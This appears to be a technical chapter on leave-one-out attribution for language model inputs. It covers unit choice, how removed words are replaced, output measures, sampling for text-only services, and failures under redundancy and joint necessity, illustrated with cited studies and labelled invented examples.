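In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced one word at a time with an underscore in a system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's message). They generated three answers for each version and measured how much a property of the answer changed, such as its length or readability. They also added whole instructions, such as "Give a detailed answer", and compared each instruction's effect with the score of its most important word.

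The two measures were positively correlated for every combination of model, dataset and instruction that Hackmann and colleagues tried. The top word's score was usually larger than the effect of the whole instruction. They had expected this, because two words in an instruction can push the answer in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

Chance may explain some of it too. The models' outputs vary randomly, and the method averages the absolute size of the changes, so even a word with no effect gets a positive score. Picking the highest of several such scores inflates the result further. And as with "less", masking a word can turn an instruction into a different one, which may have a bigger effect than removing the instruction.

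One exception was the instruction "Respond in the form of a long story", which usually lengthened GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by more than the score of any single word in it would suggest. Hackmann and colleagues think that "long" and "story" both matter but that the model needs the full phrase. Word scores would therefore have understated the instruction's effect, which a sentence score would have captured.

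*Identifying Key Terms in Prompts for Relevance Evaluation with GPT Models* (Choi, 2024) seems at first to make a stronger case for words. Choi tested 14 prompts for judging whether a passage was relevant to a query on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and measured the models' agreement with human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4 without examples in the prompt, the five best prompts averaged 0.452 and the five worst 0.351. The better prompts tended to ask whether the passage *answers* the query, and the worse ones whether it is *relevant* or *related*.

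On 200 pairs of queries and passages, asking whether the passage provides an answer led to 24 false positives, while asking whether the query and passage relate to the same topic led to 84. With the topic question, nearly all the relevant passages were accepted, but so were many that only shared a subject with the query.

The 14 prompts differ in much more than one word, so the study can't isolate the effect of "answer". The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-4 scored 0.426 both when asked whether the passage includes an answer and when asked whether a user would find the passage relevant.

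More importantly, Choi compared one wording with another, which leave-one-out never does. Deleting "answer" from "Does the passage answer the query?" leaves "Does the passage the query?", and the resulting score doesn't show that "relevant" would have been a worse choice. So the study is a good reason to care about how prompts are worded, but not to score their words by deletion. An analyst can instead use sentence scores to find the instruction that matters, write two or three alternatives and compare them on a set of documents.

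### Who can change the document and who can change the prompt

The third premise concerns the person who reads the explanation. A developer at the shop can rewrite a rule in the prompt but can't change what the customer said. Sentences are therefore convenient units to edit, and the developer can check the terms of the complaint against the original.

The owner of a web page that an advertising filter has blocked can edit the page and would like to know which words to change. CREDENCE includes an editor for this kind of experiment, in which users change a document and see its new rank. A customer using a company's chatbot, however, may never see the prompt and can't change it, so prompt scores are of little use to them.

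Inspecting a document can also lead to a fix elsewhere. Martens and Provost found from their explanations that some web pages were mislabeled in the data, which called for correcting the labels without changing the pages. The premise still holds in the common case where a team maintains a prompt and applies it to documents from outside, but these exceptions mean that the choice of units should depend on who will read the scores.

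### Reading the results

The tables below show invented results for the heater complaint with the mixed split, for four of the eight prompt sentences and five of the 70 terms. The probability of "urgent" on the full input is 0.80.

| Prompt sentence removed | Probability of "urgent" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer with one word, either 'urgent' or 'routine'." | 0.30 | +0.981 |
| "Treat a complaint as urgent if it mentions smoke, fire or an electric shock." | 0.44 | +0.598 |
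| "You sort complaints for a shop that sells household appliances." | 0.79 | +0.013 |
| "A complaint is less urgent if the customer has stopped using the product." | 0.90 | −0.118 |

| Term removed from the complaint | Probability of "urgent" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "smoke" | 0.50 | +0.470 |
| "burning smell" | 0.68 | +0.163 |
| "extension lead" | 0.75 | +0.065 |
| "receipt" | 0.79 | +0.013 |
| "unplugged" | 0.86 | −0.072 |

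The sentence with the highest score in the prompt is an instruction about format, and its score is easy to misread. Without that sentence, the model is more likely to begin with something like "This complaint", so the probability of "urgent" as the first word falls. If the probability of "routine" also falls, from 0.20 to 0.075, "urgent" is still four times as likely as "routine". In that case, the sentence made the model answer in one word but didn't affect which word it chose. Its score would have been zero if the target had been the log-odds of the two answers.

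The remaining scores are easiest to understand by comparing the tables. "Smoke" is important in the complaint, and so is the hazard rule that mentions it in the prompt. "Unplugged" counts against urgency, and so does the rule about products no longer in use. The model seems to be applying the rules to the right facts. An analyst can check this with one more run that removes both "smoke" and the hazard rule. If the probability falls to 0.42, the joint score is +0.644, well below 1.068, the sum of the separate scores. In that case, the separate scores mostly measure the same connection between the rule and the fact.

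This is one reason not to merge the tables into a single ranking. The merged list would put the hazard rule above "smoke", making the rule look more important. But the rule does nothing without a hazard to apply it to, and the smoke matters less without the rule. Sentences are also much longer than terms, and longer units usually have larger effects, so the merged ranking would partly reflect length.

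Chlenski and colleagues found another difference between units, based on their role rather than their size. They point out that removing an instruction or the question removes the task, while removing a passage sentence removes a piece of evidence. Removing the question affected the answer most. Removing a sentence of the instructions changed the model's internal state a great deal but its answer very little.

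They measured the internal change as how far the vector in the model's last layer moved. For passage sentences, this distance in one model predicted the size of another model's leave-one-out scores fairly well (r² = .425). When they included the instructions and the question, r² fell to .108, because the instructions caused large movements but had little effect on the answer.

They also checked how closely the open models agreed on the size of the movement. The median r² was .843 over all units. When they shuffled one model's values among units with the same role and position, which removed any information about what each sentence said, r² was still .681. On passage sentences alone, the same shuffle reduced r² from .599 to .046. So most of the agreement over all units came from whether a unit was an instruction, a question or part of the passage.

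The small effect of the instructions may partly be due to the target, because log-odds can stay the same when the model stops following a formatting instruction. The remaining instructions and the layout of the input may also have been enough to make the task clear. A low score for an instruction therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

It's better to rank sentences against sentences and terms against terms. To compare the prompt with the complaint, one can also remove the complaint's seven sentences one at a time, which brings the total to 86 runs. The units are then similar in size, although the difference between task and evidence remains.

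### Has anyone tested the mixed split?

No published study appears to have compared the mixed split directly with a uniform one. Kim and colleagues say that the unit can be a token, a phrase or a sentence and can differ between query and document, but they don't test whether using different units helps. Chlenski and colleagues tested sentences throughout and words throughout, but not a combination. The argument for the mixed split relies on separate findings about documents and prompts, many of them from older classifiers and search models.

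Researchers could compare the three splits directly by running the same prompts on the same documents and measuring how well each set of scores predicts the effect of removing several units together. They could also give the scores to people repairing a faulty prompt and see which split helps them most. Until someone does this, the mixed split is a sensible default for tasks like the shop's, but not an established result.

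### When to use other units

Very long documents have too many terms to test one by one. A report with 2,000 distinct terms needs 2,000 runs for the document alone, although placing the prompt first lets the computer reuse some of the work. Starting with large sections and dividing only the ones that matter takes fewer runs. Hackmann and colleagues suggest this for long prompts, going from sections to paragraphs, then sentences and finally words. This approach can miss a decisive term that occurs in several sections, because no single section then scores highly. Testing a few likely terms across the whole document helps guard against this and adds few runs.

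If the prompt is a single sentence, such as "Is this complaint urgent?", removing it leaves no task, and its score would only confirm that the model needs one. It is more useful to try other wordings, as Choi did, or to split a long sentence into clauses that each make sense alone. For a search query made up of keywords, the terms are the obvious units.

Prompts often contain examples, such as a short complaint followed by the correct label. Each example and its label should form one unit, because a complaint without a label looks like another document to judge. Examples can also serve as instructions. In Choi's experiment, GPT-4's agreement with the assessors on the prompt about the "same topic" rose from 0.209 to 0.408 when the prompt included four examples. If a prompt has both a rule and examples that illustrate it, the rule may score close to zero because the examples are enough to convey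 it.

A negation should stay with whatever it negates, so "not working" is one term. Thresholds are harder to handle. Removing a rule such as "Refer any refund above £200 to a manager" shows whether the rule affects the answer, but not whether the model applies the limit correctly. A better test is to change £200 to £100 or £300 and check whether the answer changes at the right point. Changing the amount in the customer's letter is also a better test than removing it.

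## Taking a part out and measuring what changes

After choosing the units, an analyst must decide what, if anything, to put in place of a removed unit, and which measure of the output to use. Either decision can change how the units rank. The first matters mostly for words, because a text usually still reads normally without one of its sentences.

### What to leave in the gap

In this example, the complaint mentions smoke only in the sentence "The heater gives off smoke". The table shows four ways of removing "smoke", with made-up probabilities. On the full input, "urgent" has a probability of 0.80, as before.

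| Method | What the model reads | Probability of "urgent" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The heater gives off" | 0.50 | +0.470 |
| Mask symbol | "The heater gives off ___" | 0.58 | +0.322 |
| Neutral replacement | "The heater gives off something" | 0.62 | +0.255 |
| Likely substitute | "The heater gives off heat" | 0.40 | +0.693 |

Deleting a word avoids having to choose a replacement, but it can leave the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing the word with a mask symbol marks where it was. BERT learned to predict masked words during training, so the symbol is a normal input for it. Most chat models learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, so for them the symbol is an odd string of characters.

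A neutral replacement such as "something" keeps the sentence grammatical, but a heater that gives off "something" still sounds faulty, so part of the evidence remains. The likely substitute is a word that a second language model picks to fit the gap. It makes the sentence read normally, but the sentence then describes a heater that works.

Each of the four scores compares "smoke" with something else, so none of them is the true contribution of "smoke". The +0.693 is the effect of writing "smoke" rather than "heat".

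PIZZA, an open-source tool from the interpretability company Leap, can delete a token or replace it with either a fixed string or a token that has a similar vector. Leap has no access to the tokenizers and vectors of closed models, so the tool uses those of GPT-2, a much older model. People who run a model on their own hardware can also remove a word inside the network by setting its vector to zeros or switching off the attention weights that point to it.

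### Inputs that nobody would write

Text with a deleted or masked word is often unlike anything in the training data, and a model's output on such text can be bizarre. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model used a short paragraph to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly, with a confidence of 0.78. When only "did" remained of the question, the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence had risen to 0.91.

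This was typical, as questions about Wikipedia paragraphs shrank to 2.3 words on average. People who tried to answer the shortened questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 on the originals. People split almost evenly when asked to choose between a shortened question and one cut at random to the same length.

Leave-one-out removes only one word, so its inputs are much less damaged than these. But removing one word can still make a question unanswerable. In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph described two teams. Without "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question meant, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, which seems right. The model's answer didn't depend on the team's name, and a leave-one-out score near zero would show that.

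Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who uses leave-one-out, because it shows that removing the words ranked least important can change how the remaining words are ranked. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score after one unimportant word was removed, and the lowest after a second was removed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more careful objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that when a model's confidence drops after a removal, the removal caused the drop, but they object to how people interpret the score. Readers expect it to reflect how the model learned to treat a word as evidence. When the altered input is unlike the training data, the model hasn't learned how to handle it, so its output depends partly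 on chance, such as the random numbers from which training started. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

Their thought experiment uses a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, so every explanation compares the model's prediction for a word with its prediction for that token. The token never appeared in the sentiment data, so nothing the model learned from that data determines its prediction for the token.

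Hase and colleagues also measured how much each way of removing words lowers accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on two classification tasks, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random in five different ways. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Replacing tokens with mask symbols and switching off their attention weights lowered accuracy the least, beating the next best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Averaging over likely substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. With most of a sentence missing, the model that supplies the substitutes probably has too little context to avoid writing a different sentence.

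To address this, they also trained the classifier on damaged texts, adding a copy of every training example with the same label but most of its tokens removed. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared. Scores on comprehensiveness, the test that removes the top-ranked words together, fell by as much as 24 points, which suggests that a good score on that test can come partly from how unusual the inputs are.

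This only helps people who train their own classifier. It also produces a new model, so it can't explain an answer that an existing model gave.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, had proposed a repair that leaves the model alone. Instead of one altered input, they use many, each with a different word in the gap, and weight each by how likely the word is there:

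p(answer | input without unit *i*) = Σ p(*w* | rest of the input) × p(answer | input with *w* in place of unit *i*)

The sum runs over all candidate words *w*, and BERT supplies their likelihoods. For the heater, suppose BERT gives "heat" a likelihood of 0.60, "smoke" 0.30 and "sparks" 0.10, and that the probability of "urgent" is 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90 with each word in place. The weighted average is 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.57, so "smoke" scores log 0.80 − log 0.57, or +0.339.

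Their example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol, normally used to make texts the same length, lowers this to 0.890, a large drop for a comma. BERT's suggestions for the same position include "a", which gives a probability of 0.977, and "not", which gives 0.457. But BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

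Trying all of the more than 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary for every word would be far too slow, so Kim, Yi and colleagues skipped any candidate with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less. On film reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method, compared with 0.175 when words were overwritten with the padding symbol. The method also did better on a deletion curve (an area of 0.497 against 0.528, where lower is better), although that curve used BERT to fill the gaps.

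Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that this had decided the result. They reran the comparison and added plain deletion, which the original had left out. They fine-tuned BERT classifiers for three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (about 20 tokens each), whether one sentence follows from another (24 tokens), and questions about passages (299 tokens). They used six tests in all, with these results on film reviews:

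| Test | Better if | Averaging over substitutes | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve, deleting words | Lower | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Deletion curve, filling gaps with BERT | Lower | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Accuracy after retraining without the top 10% of words | Lower | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| The same, with BERT filling the gaps | Lower | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Overlap with passages that people marked | Higher | 0.238 | 0.276 |
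| Scores that change sign when the classifier's last layer is randomized | Higher | 62.3% | 71.4% |

The first two rows show the bias. Each method does better when the test removes words the same way it does, and the same reversal occurred on the sentence-pair task. The retraining tests are fairer because they also remove the top-ranked words from the training data and train a new classifier on the result, so it is used to text with gaps. Pham and colleagues ran these tests with 10, 20 and 30% of words removed, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant, in favour of deletion. Both methods easily beat a random ranking, which left accuracy at about 89% with 10% of words removed.

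This is good evidence that averaging is no better than deletion for single words, but only weak evidence that it is worse. Deletion has a clear lead in overlap with human markings, but that overlap measures plausibility and provides little evidence about faithfulness.

The averaging method also has a flaw that follows from its formula. The original word is one of the candidates. If BERT gives it a likelihood of *q*, then

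fall in probability = (1 − *q*) × (probability on the full input − average over the other candidates)

BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 in "a good stepping stone". If replacing it with other words lowered a classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 on average, the method would register a fall of about 0.01 instead of 0.50. Any predictable word scores close to zero, however much the classifier relies on it. All three words in "hot air balloons" stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer. Predictable words are common, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49 to 65% of the time, depending on the task.

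The near-zero score for "stepping" is wrong for most people who run an attribution, because they want to know which words the output depends on. One could still defend it as a measure of what the word adds to a context that already implies it.

Pham and colleagues also found that deleting one token lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, and replacing the token with BERT's suggestions lowered it by 0.2 to 4.9. Deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. So the objection about unnatural inputs, like the one about broken grammar, applies mostly to methods that delete many tokens at once.

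### Do the results hold for current models?

All of these experiments used older models, mostly small classifiers trained for one task. Current models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, full of typos and fragments, so a missing word is probably less unusual for them than for a classifier trained on tidy film reviews. A mask symbol, however, is probably more unusual for them.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) supports the second point with a test on 2026 models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. For the smallest of them, masking random words in medical notes lowered the probability of the chosen option by 0.111 on average, about twice as much as deleting them (0.056). Random words mostly carry little evidence, so the mask symbol itself probably caused the extra drop. Hase and colleagues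 recommended mask symbols for BERT, but this result suggests checking that advice before applying it to chat models.

Deletion is the obvious choice for sentences and a reasonable default for words in a chat model. For words, the analyst can check the few top scorers by rerunning them with a neutral replacement. If a word scores high when deleted but near zero when replaced, the high score is probably due to broken grammar. In the invented example, "smoke" passes this check because it scores well above zero both ways.

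### Which number to read off

In the table below, *p* is the probability of the original answer on the full input, and *pᵢ* is its probability with unit *i* removed. The last column uses the example of deleting "smoke", which lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.50.

| Target | Score of unit *i* | Best suited to | "Smoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | log *p* − log *pᵢ* | Answers of any length | +0.470 |
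| Class probability | *p* − *pᵢ* | Labels, for readers who don't use logarithms | +0.30 |
| Log-odds | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)) | Labels with probabilities near 0 or 1 | +1.386 |
| Change of label | 1 if the top label changes, otherwise 0 | Finding what would reverse a decision | Undecided |
| Similarity of texts | 1 − similarity(original answer, new answer) | Services that return only text | 0 if the new answer is still "urgent" |

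The log-probability is the most general of these. It works for a label, a sentence or a whole summary, and the model doesn't have to generate any new text. For long answers, many tools divide it by the number of tokens. This doesn't change the ranking of units for a given answer, because the answer's length is fixed.

Class probabilities are easier to explain to other people. For example, "Without this word, the probability of 'urgent' falls from 80% to 50%" needs no further explanation. Probabilities are less useful when the model is nearly certain.

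Delaunay illustrates this with a medical note that contains two warning signs. Removing one of them lowers the evidence for the chosen answer from 4.5 to 2.8 in log-odds, a large drop. But the probability only moves from 0.989 to 0.943, which looks like almost nothing. The reason is the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, an effect called saturation. The same loss of 1.7 would have lowered a probability of 0.50 to 0.15. Redundancy can also make the change in probability small, when the remaining warning sign is enough for the same answer.

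Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't help here. The warning sign scores just 0.048 in log-probability, because log *p* is also nearly flat when *p* is close to 1. Log-probabilities spread out small values, such as 0.002 and 0.001, but only log-odds spread out values near 1 as well.

But near certainty, log-odds magnify trivial changes as much as important ones. The comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" scores 0.095 in log-probability but 1.75 in log-odds, slightly more than the warning sign in the medical note. A change in probability from 0.9999 to 0.9998 scores 0.69 in log-odds. Delaunay treats any probability above 0.9999 as 0.9999, and any below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which keeps the log-odds from becoming infinite but doesn't stop them from magnifying trivial changes. Knowing what score an irrelevant unit gets is therefore especially important with log-odds.

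Log-odds also has two versions, which can give very different scores. The version in the table compares the answer with everything else the model might have written. The other, which Chlenski and colleagues used for true-or-false questions, compares it with one specific alternative, such as "routine". The shop's instruction to answer with one word scores +2.234 in the first version, the highest score yet for the heater complaint, but zero in the second, because it affects only the format of the answer. The second version is better for finding out why the model chose one label over the other. The two versions are identical when a question allows only two answers, like the yes-or-no questions in Delaunay's experiments.

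It is sometimes better not to cancel out the effect of format, because a high score for a format instruction can show which part of the prompt needs fixing. Leap gave GPT-3.5 a short puzzle in which Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and John then enters the room. The prompt asked what John thinks is in the box and ended with "Answer in 1 word". The model got it wrong. The word "word" scored 0.31, while each piece of "pencils" scored 0.09. When Leap changed the instruction about length, the answer improved.

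The coarsest measure is whether the model's label changes. It suits someone who wants to contest a decision and needs to know what would have reversed it. But removing one unit rarely changes the label, as the small losses of accuracy in Pham and colleagues' experiments suggest, so most units score zero and the analyst can't rank them.

Analysts measure the similarity between texts mainly when they can't get the model's probabilities. They let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. Common methods turn both texts into vectors and measure the angle between them, or use BERTScore, which pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other. Both can miss a reversal in meaning. "The heater is safe to use" and "The heater is not safe to use" share nearly all their words, and many similarity measures rate such pairs as close. *Multi-Level Explanations for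 Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure that should catch such reversals. It uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and takes the log-odds that one answer follows from the other.

### When the model returns only text

A chat service that returns only text usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so two answers to the same input can differ. A single new answer after removing a part is therefore weak evidence of that part's effect.

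Suppose the service answers "urgent" to the full complaint 90% of the time and flips to "routine" the other 10%. An analyst who removes each of the 70 terms in turn and queries the service once per removal should expect about seven flips even if none of the terms matters. If removing "smoke" raises the flip rate to 30%, a single new answer will still be "urgent" 70% of the time, so the analyst will probably miss the effect.

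The remedy is to ask many times and compare the rates. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed for each version of the input:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*b* − *a*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two flip rates and *m* is their mean. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 10% and 30%, the calculation is (1.109 + 0.460)² / 0.04, or 62 answers per version. Larger effects need far fewer answers and smaller ones far more:

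| Flip rate on the full input | Flip rate after the removal | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |

Ten answers per version are far too few to tell a 10% flip rate from a 30% one. If the original complaint had the 10% rate and the altered one the 30% rate, the altered complaint would still produce no more flips than the original about one time in five.

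With the mixed split, the heater complaint has 79 versions, so collecting 62 answers for each takes 4,898 runs. Someone who can read the probabilities needs only 79. Testing 78 units with a false-alarm rate of 5% will still flag about four that don't matter. Retesting the flagged units on fresh answers guards against this and takes few extra runs.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely token every time. This removes most of the randomness but hides any effect too small to change the top choice. If removing "smoke" lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.90 to 0.70, the model still answers "urgent" at temperature zero.

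Flip rates only work when answers fall into a few categories. For free text, there is Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, developed for auditing closed models. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers to the original input, 40 in their code, and as many to the altered one.
2. Turn every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
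3. Compute the "energy distance" between the two sets. This is twice the average distance between an original and an altered answer, minus the average distance within the original set, minus the average distance within the altered set. If the removal changed nothing, the result should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle all 80 answers into two random groups of 40 and compute the distance again, 500 times. The share of shuffles that give at least as large a distance is the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result.

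The method is valuable because it uses whole sets of answers. In an example about a patient with heart failure, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, but a coloured heat map of the same prompt would still have shown five dark words.

Rauba and colleagues replace each word with near-synonyms suggested by GPT-4 instead of deleting it, so their scores show how sensitive the answer is to wording, not what each word contributes. If "smoke" becomes "fumes" and the answer stays the same, "smoke" scores near zero however important it is. The method would become leave-one-out if its first step deleted words and the rest stayed the same.

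They also average the p-values over a word's synonyms, so a harmless synonym can hide a harmful one. For example, p-values of 0.00 and 0.60 average 0.30, which looks like no effect. The sample of 40 answers is also small. A test with 40 answers per version would detect a difference between simple flip rates of 10% and 30% only about 61% of the time.

The tests used models from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as small open models. The numbers will differ for newer models, but repeated answers are still needed wherever a service samples its output.

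### Does similarity beat log-probability?

In PromptExp, Dong and colleagues compared three measures of change and found that similarity in meaning worked best. They scored the words of a sentiment prompt with each measure, replaced the top-ranked words with random ones, and counted how often the label flipped, then did the same with the bottom-ranked words. If a measure is good, replacing the top-ranked words should flip the label often, and replacing the bottom-ranked words should rarely flip it.

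| Measure of change | Llama 2, top words | Llama 2, bottom words | GPT-3.5, top words | GPT-3.5, bottom words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 68% | 29% | 70% | 8% |
| Log-probability | 60% | 37% | 63% | 9% |
| Shared tokens | 53% | 38% | 55% | 5% |

In another test, they added "Give a short answer" to prompts and checked whether its score rose with the number of words it saved. For Llama 2, the correlation was 0.33 for similarity scores and 0.21 for log-probability scores. For GPT-3.5, it was 0.20 for similarity scores and close to zero (−0.06) for log-probability scores.

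But their log-probability measure differs from the one in the table of targets, which is the probability of the original answer given the altered prompt. In theirs, the model writes a new answer, and the measure is based on the probability of each original token at the same position in that new answer. Once the new answer is a word longer or shorter than the original, the positions no longer match.

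The GPT-3.5 scores had a further problem, because OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When an original token wasn't among them, Dong and colleagues set its log-probability to zero, which means a probability of 100%. If removing a word made an original token so unlikely that it dropped out of the top 20, that token was therefore counted as certain, and the word got a lower score. Some of the most important words may have ended up near the bottom as a result.

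Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the proper version, the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, and came to the opposite conclusion. They ranked parts of news articles by their effect on a model's summary, using several measures of change. They then removed the top-ranked parts and scored each ranking with BERTScore, log-probability, and a second model's estimate of how well the new summary supports the old one. Rankings tended to do best on the measure used to produce them, the same bias that Pham and colleagues found, but the log-probability ranking did well on all three. They recommend log-probability wherever it is available, and found that BERTScore came closest to it among the measures that need only text.

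Their summarization model was small and predates today's chat models, so the ranking of the text-only measures may not carry over. Two reasons to prefer log-probability also hold without that experiment. It detects changes too small to alter the text, and it needs one run per unit, where a comparison of sampled answers may need 62. Similarity is a sensible fallback when a service returns only text.

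### A checklist for a run

1. Change nothing but the unit. Keep the same model version, settings and order of the input, and ask one question per run. When Delaunay put two questions in a single request, the smallest model changed its answer to the yes-or-no question on 11.7% of inputs.
2. Save the original answer and choose the target before looking at any scores. Use log-probability for free text and log-odds between the two labels for a choice between labels. If only text is available, decide how many answers to collect per version.
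3. Generate the altered inputs and read a few of them. Look for stray spaces, for a rule that now means the opposite, and for a "removed" word that is still there in another form.
4. Remove some irrelevant units as a control. In the heater complaint, these could be "receipt", the customer's greeting and the day of the week. Choose controls of about the same length as the units under test, five or more if possible, and score them in exactly the same way.
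5. Compare every score with the controls. If they range from −0.02 to +0.03, a term that scores +0.025 has shown nothing. If a control itself scores high, as the comma did, try another way of removing units before trusting any of the results.
6. Run the top few units again with a neutral replacement, or with fresh answers if the scores came from sampled text. Drop any unit whose score disappears or changes sign.
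7. Report the target and the way of removing units along with the scores. "Smoke" scored anything from +0.255 to +0.693 in the first table of this section, and a reader who sees only one of those numbers can't tell what it means.

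## When removing one part at a time gives the wrong answer

Leave-one-out attribution can mislead even when the units are sensible and the removals are clean. When one unit is removed, the model can still use everything else, including any second copy of the same evidence and what it learned in training. Some pairs of units also work only in combination, so removing either one destroys the effect of both.

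### Redundancy

In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026), three AI agents give the same perfect answer, and any team with at least one of them earns 14 points.

| Team | Points |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 14 |
| Any two of them | 14 |
| Any one of them | 14 |
| Nobody | 0 |

The team earns 14 points with or without A, so A's leave-one-out score is 14 − 14 = 0. B and C also score 0, although the team would earn nothing if all three were removed. Since the three are interchangeable, an equal split of the credit would give each 14/3, or about 4.67 points.

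Partial overlap causes a smaller error. In one medical case, three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. These numbers are consistent with overlap, although Jiang, Zhu and Zhu present the case as a failure without redundancy. If the third agent never adds anything, the first would earn 6 points alone, the second 14 alone, and the two together 14, so the second covered everything the first contributed.

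Delaunay tested redundancy with planted triggers, instructing a model to label a routine medical note "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Because these words have no medical meaning, the experimenter knows exactly which ones caused the label. For a case with n triggers, the table shows what share of the n top-ranked words were triggers. It includes only cases where the model obeyed the rule.

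| Planted rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 22 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two triggers is enough | 28 | 0.714 | 0.000 |
| Any of three triggers is enough | 28 | 0.643 | 0.405 |
| Both of two triggers are needed | 26 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

With two redundant triggers, removing one left the probability of "immediate" between 0.97 and 0.999. Leave-one-out still found most of the triggers, probably because the resulting tiny drops in probability were often larger than those for ordinary words. These are rough estimates from few cases, as the uneven results for the random ranking suggest. Shapley values found every trigger under both redundant rules.

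Real documents also repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about long documents that mix text with charts and tables. In one document, a poll result of 92% appears in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both on page 34. In the paper's test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions relied on a fact with a copy outside the places the benchmark lists as evidence. A language model did the annotation, and a small check by two human reviewers suggests the true rate is about 30%. Repetition was especially common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) because they give the same figure in several statements.

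Yuan and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and whose fact had a copy, and asked them again with the fact hidden. Across four models, 76 to 94% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed evidence was hidden, but only 20 to 53% did when every known copy was hidden. For 41 to 56% of the answers, testing only the listed evidence would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 such answers. The researchers also made sure that a copy was always present, so these figures don't measure how often the test fails overall.

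Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, applied leave-one-out to the reasoning that models write before they answer. They deleted one step at a time from correct solutions to maths problems and checked whether the answer was still right. Of 11,549 steps, 205 (1.8%) were individually critical, meaning that deleting that step alone made the answer wrong. The share ranged from 0 to 8.9% across four models and two sets of problems.

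The other 98% of the steps may still have contributed. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for the right answer in at least half of the solutions. In one 86-step solution, the first step settled the answer and the rest went over it again. However, the test never removed every step, so the model may have been able to solve some of these problems without any written reasoning. In those cases, the explanation would be closer to prior knowledge than to redundancy.

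### Joint necessity

Scores can also be too large. Suppose that a medical note counts as "immediate" only if it contains both "velvet" and "cobalt", with these made-up probabilities:

| Words removed | Probability of "immediate" | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | |
| "velvet" | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| "cobalt" | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Each word gets credit for the whole effect, because removing either one breaks the rule. The two scores add up to 1.94, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. The problem was milder in the heater complaint, where the hazard rule and "smoke" scored a total of 1.068 when removed separately but only 0.644 when removed together.

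When two units have an effect only together, leave-one-out still detects both. In Delaunay's experiment, it found both triggers every time. But it credits each unit with the whole joint effect, which can change how they rank against other units. Suppose units A and B add 8 points to a result only when both are present, and C adds 6 points by itself. Leave-one-out gives A and B 8 each and C 6, so C ranks last. Splitting the joint effect equally gives A and B 4 each, so C ranks first.

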